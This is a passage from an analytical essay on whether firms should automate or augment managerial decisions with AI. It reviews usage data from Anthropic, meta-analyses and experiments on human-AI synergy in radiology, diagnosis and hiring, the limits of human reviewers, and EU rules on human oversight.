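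Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) illustrates the difference between automation and augmentation with "translate this into French" and "let's write this report together". The border is less clear than these examples suggest. Someone who sends an email back to the AI three times for changes is shaping the result, and Raisch and Krakowski might well call that augmentation.

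In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that automated conversations had overtaken augmented ones on Claude.ai, its chat service. Three months later, augmented conversations were ahead again. The table uses Anthropic's figures, with the August totals calculated from the changes it reported.

| Conversations on Claude.ai | Augmented | Automated | Directive conversations (part of automated) |
|---|---|---|---|
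| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026. That month, automation fell sharply in traffic through the API, where it had been dominant. Firms and developers use the API to build Claude into their own software.

This looks like the swing that paradox theory predicts, but the Index doesn't follow the same task or firm over time. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged more joint work in late 2025. It didn't find that people had returned to joint work because automation failed.

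Changes in who uses the service can also move the shares. Suppose 60 of 100 coding conversations and 30 of 100 other conversations are automated, for an overall share of 45%. If half the coding conversations move to another product, the automated share falls to 60 of 150, or 40%, even though nobody does any task differently. Something like this may have happened, because Anthropic found that coding was moving from joint work on Claude.ai to more automated use through the API.

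That move fits Raisch and Krakowski's claim that joint work leads to automation. However, people who had signed up at least six months earlier worked with Claude more iteratively than newer users did, and were much less likely to hand over a task with a directive. If joint work regularly taught people how to automate, one might expect the reverse. But early users may simply differ from later ones, and some may have moved their automated work to the API.

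The newest report, from June 2026, compares how much people delegate in different products. The median chat that produced a blog post or an article took 13 rounds of discussion. In Claude Code, a tool that can work by itself for hours, the median session for the same kind of output had one human prompt. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat on a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and Anthropic still found a gap when both products ran on the same model. The nature of a task therefore doesn't determine how people will do it, which supports Raisch and Krakowski against the business books they criticise. The comparison doesn't show that automation leads to augmentation, or the reverse.

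None of these shares measures how many jobs AI has automated. Each conversation counts once, whether it replaces a minute of work or a week. Many conversations also have nothing to do with a job. In February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude.ai were personal and 12% were coursework. To study jobs, Anthropic uses a separate measure that accounts for how long each task takes and how many people work in each occupation.

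The shares don't measure decisions either. When a recruiter tells Claude to summarise ten CVs, the Index counts the conversation as automation because it is directive, even if she reads every CV herself before choosing. It would count a long discussion of selection criteria as augmentation, even if the recruiter then used those criteria to reject 1,000 people automatically. The Index also covers only one company's products, and that company has a commercial interest in how people see their effects.

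### Is full automation impossible?

Raisch and Krakowski claim that technical and social limits make it impossible to fully automate complex managerial processes in the foreseeable future. They wrote before current AI models existed, and some of the four limits they cite are more convincing today than others.

Machines are no longer limited to the task they were trained for. By November 2025, Anthropic could identify more than 3,000 different work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai. In Raisch and Krakowski's example, HR managers had to spend hours coordinating meetings to keep hiring in line with the firm's strategy. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents at Anthropic that now take part in workplace chats and schedule meetings. People may still have to agree on the strategy, but a single agent can do many of the surrounding tasks.

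AI's lack of common sense is a weaker objection to letting it decide than it used to be. Raisch and Krakowski thought managers had to make the final choice because no codified data existed on matters such as cultural fit. A language model can read interview transcripts and colleagues' notes, and teams of forecasting bots have matched professional forecasters on questions that have no standard formula. But AI is still unreliable on some tasks that look similar to ones it does well, and it can't use what a manager knows but never records.

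Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in 2026 and asked which tasks AI would never be able to do. The most common answers involved judgement and awareness of context, and experienced workers were especially likely to mention trust and managing people. These answers are the opinions of frequent users, about 30% of whom worked in computing or mathematics. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year.

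AI can now also handle some tasks that require social skill, since a voice agent did well at interviewing applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment. A few applicants refused to talk to it, so automation is now limited partly by what people will accept. Symrise's perfumers still have an advantage over AI because they can smell.

The argument that AI lacks purpose is the strongest. An agent can choose its own intermediate steps, but people set the firm's goals, and Raisch and Krakowski argue that only people can take responsibility for the result. A process can still be fully automated, however. Managers can set the goal of a hiring system and take responsibility for its results without taking part in any individual decision, which is how automation normally works.

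"Impossible" is therefore too strong. Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory lends the claim some support, saying that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database and that complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their errors (Fortune, 2026). But an occupation contains many processes. A firm could automate the hiring of call-centre staff from advertisement to offer and still have plenty of other work for its HR managers.

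## Do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

Before a firm automates a decision, it needs to know what it would lose. The business books that favour augmentation predict a real loss, on the assumption that a manager and a model catch each other's errors. Supporters of automation expect little or no loss, because they think the manager mostly adds noise. Researchers can test this by giving the same kind of case to people alone, to the AI alone and to the two together. If the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, there is synergy, and removing either one would make the firm's decisions worse.

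Many studies, like the one of support agents in the Philippines, don't test the AI alone. Both sides of the argument can accept the gains they report, because a person who sees a good model's answers will usually improve even if she only copies some of them. The gain over the person alone is the right measure mainly where a firm must keep a person in the decision, such as for legal reasons.

### The average of 106 experiments

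Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave them 370 comparisons. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted each result to an effect size called Hedges' g:

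g = (average score of the pair − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The full formula also corrects for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the person and AI together scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone.

On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23) but much better than the person alone (g = +0.64). Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, called the lack of synergy "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

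| Comparisons | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a loan. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as text or an image. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creation tasks, so their positive average could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit joint work because they combine parts that need insight with routine parts that AI does well.

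In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually had the last word. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.87, so they provide very little evidence about whether dividing a task works.

### Birds and hotel reviews

Whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two depended heavily on which one was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which people saw an AI's prediction for each case. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people were more accurate on one than on the other.

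| | Classifying birds | Spotting fake hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 81% | 55% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 90% | 69% |

A rough calculation shows why one pair succeeded and the other failed. Suppose the person's errors were unrelated to the AI's, and the pair was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Exactly one of them would then be right on about 36% of the birds and 48% of the reviews. On those birds, always trusting the person would be right 61% of the time, but the pair's overall accuracy of 90% implies that people chose correctly 86% of the time. On those reviews, always trusting the AI would be right 69% of the time, but people chose correctly only about 60% of the time.

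Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The design of the experiments may also be part of the explanation, because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who is better than the AI gets extra information from it, which she can ignore. When the AI is better, she has to choose when to overrule it, and too many wrong overrides bring the pair's score below what the AI would get alone.

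If this pattern holds, synergy will become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks. The overlap model of Amin and colleagues predicts the same. But the pattern comes from comparing different experiments, so it doesn't show what happens on a single task as the AI improves.

The average also doesn't fully reflect how serious errors were, because many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average. The comparison also relies on knowing, after the fact, which of the two did better. A firm that has never tested its software lacks this knowledge and might automate a task that its staff do better.

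### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the meta-analysis makes joint work look worse than it could be. They re-examined its 74 studies and found only 10 in which any participants were told the right answer after each case. Someone who never finds out whether the AI was right has little chance of learning when to trust it. In a typical study, people also judged about 30 cases in a single session without practice.

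Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, average synergy was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was about +0.3 (95% interval −0.18 to +0.48). Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is. People may find an explanation for a wrong answer convincing until they learn that the answer was wrong.

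This evidence is thin. The result for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for the meta-analysis's other factors one at a time, but they still call the finding correlational.

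They also examined three studies that had recorded every answer. People learned to follow a better AI over time, provided they had useful signals to learn from. That would reduce the losses in the meta-analysis, but a person who always follows a better AI can only equal it, so to beat it she also has to learn when it is wrong.

Managers often get worse feedback than the participants in those 10 studies. A recruiter, for example, waits months for feedback on the applicants she hires and gets none on those she rejects.

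### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Two of the researchers behind the fact-checking experiment joined a larger team to test whether professionals use advice better than online workers do. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

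The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. When they saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy didn't improve.

Gains and losses cancelled out on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes by the radiologists. The first was giving the AI's predictions too little weight. In the model that best fits the radiologists' answers, a prediction that should by itself multiply a radiologist's estimate of the odds of disease by ten multiplies it by only about 1.8. This mistake alone can't make her less accurate than she would be without the AI, because she still adjusts her estimate in the right direction.

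The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence when it is based on the same X-ray they have examined. In an invented example, 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a shadow puts one patient's chance at 50%. The AI estimates 30% from the same image. She raises her estimate because 30% is three times the usual rate. But she has already counted the shadow, so the AI's lower figure may be a reason to reduce her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them on average.

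Agarwal and colleagues conclude that in most cases either a radiologist or the AI should decide alone. They calculate that the two would do best to work together on many more cases if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own information, so training could change this conclusion.

There is some evidence that these mistakes extend beyond radiology. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the AI recommended an answer without giving a probability, and people again gave it too little weight. Behaviour may also change with regular use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs during their normal work. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply after it was introduced, which could mean that they learned to use it well or that they came to trust it too much.

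### Combining separate judgements

Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine the AI's predictions with estimates that radiologists had made without the AI. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the combination scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained information that could improve on the AI's predictions, but the radiologists had not managed to use it without the formula.

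Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a much larger set of cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. They used 2,133 written descriptions of patients and 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had made from them. They gave the same descriptions to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The doctors and the models did not see each other's answers.

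Each doctor or model could list several diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers then gave every diagnosis a score:

score = sum of (weight of each source / rank on its list)

A first choice gets the source's full weight, and a second choice gets half. The researchers based the weights on how accurate the doctors and each model had been on a separate group of cases.

For example, suppose a doctor has a weight of 1 and a model has a weight of 1.2. The doctor lists a blood clot first and pneumonia second, while the model lists heart failure first and a blood clot second. The blood clot scores 1 + 1.2/2 = 1.6, heart failure scores 1.2 and pneumonia scores 0.5. The doctor has corrected the model's first choice, even though the model has more weight.

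Adding one doctor improved the results of every model, although four of the five models were better than the average doctor. A single doctor and a single model together also beat either one alone. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to doctors and models making different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual doctor named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Right answers accumulated points because they coincided, while wrong answers were spread over a huge number of possible diseases. The models were more likely to share a wrong answer with each other than with a doctor.

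Combining separate answers can work where advice fails because nobody has to judge, case by case, whether to trust the AI. The doctor answers first, so the AI's mistakes can't influence her answer. The formula then weights the two answers by their past accuracy rather than by how confident she feels. A formula fitted to past cases can also account for information that the person and the AI share, which the radiologists failed to do.

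However, the method saves no labour, because the doctor still makes a complete diagnosis. The benefit of adding a doctor was smallest for the best model, and today's models are much better than the ones in the study. The cases came from a training platform whose editors may have favoured instructive ones, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what a hospital could expect. They also didn't test what happens when a doctor sees the combined answer and makes the final decision. The combined answer would then be advice, which the doctor might misuse in the same ways.

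To use this method in hiring, a firm could have a recruiter rate each applicant, then use a formula to combine her rating with the model's score. This would still be augmentation because her judgement would affect every result, even though she wouldn't make the final choice. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may report their views strategically once they know a system will combine them with an AI's output. For example, a recruiter whose rating counts for a third of the total could give her favourite 100 and everyone else zero.

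Vito Trianni, one of the researchers, suggests in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* that the approach could also work in law, disaster response and climate policy. Setting the weights would be difficult in those fields, because the formula needs enough past cases with known right answers.

### Generative AI and conversation

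In much of the research on advice, the AI gave one fixed answer. With generative AI, people can ask questions, challenge an answer and have it revised, which might help them find the AI's mistakes.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with management consultants, tested how access to a chatbot affected their work. According to *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), AI assistance improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. The experiment therefore showed that a chatbot can make skilled people worse at part of their job, but its results are no guide to which tasks a current model would handle badly. The effect of access is also a gain or loss relative to the person alone, so it doesn't establish synergy, which requires the pair to outperform the AI alone as well.

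Ju and Aral ran an experiment in October 2024 in which 2,234 people made advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with another person or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement.

People working with the agent produced 50% more advertisements each than people in human pairs. But a human pair has two workers, so a person with an agent produced about a quarter fewer than the pair did together. Independent raters scored the human–AI teams' text higher and their images lower. Their texts were also more alike, which could matter to a firm that wants a varied campaign. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed similarly on clicks, cost per click and reading time.

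This is useful evidence for a manager deciding whether to add a colleague or an agent to a project. It doesn't test synergy, because no person or agent worked alone. A person alone might have produced as many advertisements as a person with an agent, or the agent might have done just as well without the person.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. People also improved when they worked with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 39% right alone. With both models, then, the person and the AI together beat the better of the two, and people improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself.

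The researchers then applied the same method to an older experiment in which people received the AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. This suggests that conversation helps people question an AI's answer or get a better one from it, although the two experiments also differed in their tasks and the AI they used.

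Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more out of it, but they were no better at solving problems by themselves. A firm that gives its best analysts the job of working with AI may therefore overlook some of the people who would do it best.

However, conversation has not produced synergy in general. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = +0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse on average than the better of the two (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18).

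Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the case for dividing work by performance, but the researchers caution that studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. They checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so they may have missed errors the AI agents made.

### What remains untested for managers

The experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus tested models that are now well behind the best. *AutoAnalysis* is recent, but it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which often appear long after researchers collect their data. A current model would probably do better alone on many of these tasks, which would make synergy harder. It might also explain its answers better or ask the person for information it lacks, which could make synergy easier. Results from older models can't show which effect is larger.

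The tasks also differ from much of what managers do. An X-ray or a multiple-choice question comes with nearly all the relevant information and a standard for judging the answer. A manager choosing a supplier may know things that aren't written down, and people may disagree about what counts as a good choice. This private knowledge should give joint work an advantage, as the radiologists' use of clinical history suggests, but only if the manager combines it correctly with the AI's advice.

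The hiring studies by Hoffman and colleagues and by Jabarian and Henkel don't measure synergy, because in neither did a machine make the final choice alone. To measure it, a firm would have to assign similar applicants at random to a recruiter, to a current model and to the two together, then follow the people it hired long enough to see how they performed. It could add a fourth group in which a formula combines separate ratings from the recruiter and the model. Vaccaro recommends randomised comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, according to MIT Sloan, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

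## Can human reviewers catch a machine's errors?

Even when a person and an AI together do slightly worse on average than the AI alone, the person may be worth keeping for the few disastrous errors she prevents. Her value depends on how many errors she catches and how many good decisions she makes worse.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a bank's tool decides 1,000 loan applications a week and gets 20 of them wrong (the figures are invented). One reviewer working 40 hours has 2.4 minutes for each application. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can check only 160 a week, and if she picks them at random, she will see about three of the 20 errors. Ben Green, a public-policy professor at the University of Michigan, has pointed out that people who oversee algorithms often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm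 oversight* (2025).

Giving a reviewer more time won't help much if she has only the form that the tool has already read. She may notice that the tool misread it, but she can't tell that the applicant lied about his salary unless she can call his employer. She will also find it hard to stay alert for errors when 98% of the tool's decisions are right, because most mornings she won't find any.

Finally, she needs real authority to override the tool. If she must write a justification for every override but none for an approval, approving is the easier choice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a hiring manager who knows how to assess applicants, has some training in reading the tool's scores and is free to ignore them. The manager is also responsible for finishing the task quickly, and her boss could easily care more about speed than about oversight.

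Even a reviewer with all of this can do harm by overturning correct decisions. Suppose she reviews all 1,000 applications and catches eight of the 20 errors. She reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overturns fewer than eight of the 980 correct decisions, or less than 1%. If the tool made 200 errors and she caught the same share, she could wrongly overturn almost 10% of the correct decisions and still reduce the total. A more accurate tool is therefore harder to improve on, unless the errors the reviewer catches are much more serious than the ones she adds.

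### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A recruiter might reject a good applicant because a screening tool gave them a low score, or miss a forged reference because the tool didn't flag it. It is often sensible to accept the output of a tool that is usually right, so a reviewer who lets an error through isn't necessarily biased.

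A reviewer may also skip checks that would be worth making for her employer but not for her. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who puts in the effort of checking while the employer judges the results. Even a rational worker may then delegate too much and check too little. Small differences in people's ability to verify the AI's work can also lead to very different behaviour, so the same tool can improve one person's work and worsen another's.

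Some people reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person, because they had also seen it make mistakes. They were more forgiving of a person who made similar mistakes. The same researchers found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

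A firm can't stop its staff from both accepting a tool's bad recommendations and rejecting its good ones by telling them to trust the tool more, or less. Even if a reviewer accepts 95% of the recommendations, the 5% they reject may not be the bad ones.

### Recruiters with a better AI

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people check less when they have a better tool. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job and told them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each person's real mathematics score. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them how accurate their tool was.

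He used a simple model to explain why he expected the better tool to reduce effort. A recruiter earns 1 for a correct decision and can pay C to examine an applicant closely enough to be certain. She does so only if, given the tool's assessment, the chance that the applicant is suitable is between C and 1 − C. Suppose that C is 0.1 and that a weak tool's recommendation has an 80% chance of being right for every applicant. Following it would earn her 0.8 on average and checking would earn her 0.9, so she checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If a better tool's recommendations each have a 92% chance of being right, following them earns her 0.92 on average, so she stops checking and gets 8% of the decisions wrong.

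The recruiters behaved much as he expected. Those with the 75% tool spent longer on each application and opened more of it than those with the 85% tool. They also did better on a ten-point measure that combined accuracy with confidence. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, their lead was too small to rule out chance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, used the regression results to estimate how often each group was right. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without a tool, 75.4% with the 75% tool and 74.4% with the 85% tool. Recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, so failing to notice its mistakes does not explain their lower accuracy. They lost more than ten percentage points by overriding good advice, about the same as if they had overridden 15% of the recommendations at random (0.85 × 0.85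 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%).

The recruiters with the weaker tool roughly matched its accuracy, so about half of their overrides were right. Random overrides would have been right only a quarter of the time. The extra effort may therefore have improved their overrides, but the overrides still added almost nothing to the tool's accuracy.

Dell'Acqua concludes, as Athey and colleagues did from their model, that a firm may get better results by pairing people with a less accurate AI. But his model assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the right answer, whereas the real recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time without a tool. A firm with the 85% accurate tool would have done much better by letting it decide alone. This might not have been true if the recruiters had known something the tool didn't, but they had only the application.

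Dell'Acqua also described the two tools differently, telling one group that its tool performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its tool performed "well" and made "some". Collins points out that the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools' accuracy. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find a difference in the groups' accuracy, though he is more hopeful about the results on time and effort.

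Recruiters trusted even the tool that was always right too little, and overrode some of its recommendations. Those with more recruiting experience did worse with it than those with less. The experienced recruiters did better with the tool that was right 75% of the time, where thinking for themselves was more useful.

### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

A reviewer's care may also depend on what the firm calls its software. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their firm listed AI agents on its organisation chart or work chart. The researchers then invited the managers to an experiment in which each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. Some were told that they had drafted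 the documents with an AI tool, some that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee on their team, and some that the drafts came from a human employee named Alex.

After dropouts and an attention check, 813 managers remained. On average, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Managers caught about 41% of the planted errors whichever label they saw. This may be the study's most worrying result for a firm that relies on human review, although the time limit probably lowered the catch rate.

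Results differed between the two labels only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organization charts. The table gives the average for those who saw the "AI tool" label and adds the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label.

| Managers at firms that list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
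| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

These managers scored 16% lower with the "AI employee" label on the main measure of review quality, which also counts false alarms. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports the same figure from the July 2026 version of the study. In the article, Wiles says managers who see the AI as an employee think they are delegating rather than using a tool.

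Asking for a second review was usually the right choice, not necessarily a way of avoiding work. The researchers rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught most, and managers caught well under half on average. They also made the right choice more often with the "AI employee" label. But a second reviewer who catches only 30% or 40% of the errors will still miss most of what the first one missed.

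The subgroup result should be replicated before firms rely on it. If 23% of the 813 managers came from firms that list AI agents, the subgroup had roughly 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. Such firms also differ from others, for example by being larger, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,200 managers as finding an 18% drop in errors found, without saying that the drop applied only to this subgroup.

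### Taking over from an AI agent at Alibaba

A reviewer who spots a failure still has to fix it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that chatted with customers directly, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The study covered 680,676 chats.

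Alibaba gave the agent only standardised problems, which made up less than a tenth of the chats. The supervisors handled the rest and could take over from the agent at any time. An algorithm also monitored the agent's chats and called in the supervisor if the agent couldn't handle a request or the customer seemed frustrated.

Service was about 3% faster overall, but neither customers' ratings nor the share who came back with the same problem changed significantly. Ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale in the chats that were suitable for the agent. They rose by 0.09 in the others, probably because the supervisors could pay more attention to those chats. The supervisors switched away from them less often than workers without the agent did.

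The researchers then took 11,069 chats that the agent had started and compared them with similar chats that people handled from the beginning. They treated their logarithmic estimates of duration as percentages, which exaggerates large falls and understates large rises, so the table shows the correctly converted figures.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
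|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| The algorithm flagged a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| The algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |

Supervisors rescued the chats with technical failures, though this took some extra time. They mostly failed to rescue those in which the customer was already frustrated. The algorithm tended to flag these chats late, and supervisors then put in less effort, sending an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure, and doing less to look for information or offer solutions. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, suggests in the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers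 try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer.

Pay may have contributed too. Alibaba tied workers' pay to service quality in the chats they handled themselves, but apparently paid only by volume for chats suitable for the agent. Paying by volume gave supervisors little reason to persist with a difficult customer, but it can't explain why they tried harder after technical failures, since the pay was the same.

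The results for frustrated customers probably make the supervisors look worse than they were. The researchers matched chats on characteristics such as the type of problem and the customer's history, but some customers would have become angry with anyone. The difference between frustrated and ordinary customers therefore includes some anger that the agent and the supervisor did not cause.

Supervisors started only 19% of the takeovers themselves, and the algorithm prompted the rest. They were often handling several chats at once, so they relied on software to alert them. This arrangement also missed a problem that no takeover could have fixed. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone gave much lower ratings but came back no more often than other customers, so a supervisor watching for unsolved problems would have seen nothing wrong.

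The agent dates from 2024, and a current one would probably need human help less often. But a better agent wouldn't by itself fix late alerts, and a supervisor who rarely has to step in may be slower to notice when she should.

### What the law requires

Two European Union laws deal directly with human involvement in such decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job can have such effects. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give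 their side and contest the decision.

A firm might try to get around the word "solely" by adding someone who approves everything. Under European regulators' guidance, this doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A firm whose software rejects 990 of 1,000 applicants before a manager sees the other ten would therefore have trouble arguing that a person decided to reject the 990.

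Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every hiring or credit decision.

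These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for hiring and credit systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, as the law firm VdA notes. Until December 2027, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU rule on human involvement for firms that automate hiring or lending.

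### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence mostly shows that they can't. If so, requiring a human reviewer does little to protect the public, but it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use. An agency can point to the reviewer instead of defending a questionable tool, and both the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

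Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. Green was writing about governments, but a bank's board could ask its managers for the same evidence.

Supporters of human review can reply that much of it fails because organisations design it badly. The Alibaba supervisors dealt well with technical failures when an alert came early and showed them where to look. Managers in the org-chart experiment had 20 minutes for up to five documents, and a firm could give its reviewers longer. It could also occasionally plant errors to measure how many they catch, and use the results to train them.

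Feedback should also help, but reviewers need enough of it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practised on eight applications with their tool and learned after each one whether they were right. A tool that is 85% accurate makes about one error in eight recommendations, so most of them had little chance to learn what its errors looked like. A firm could instead collect a few hundred past errors, mix them with correct decisions, and have its reviewers practise on both.

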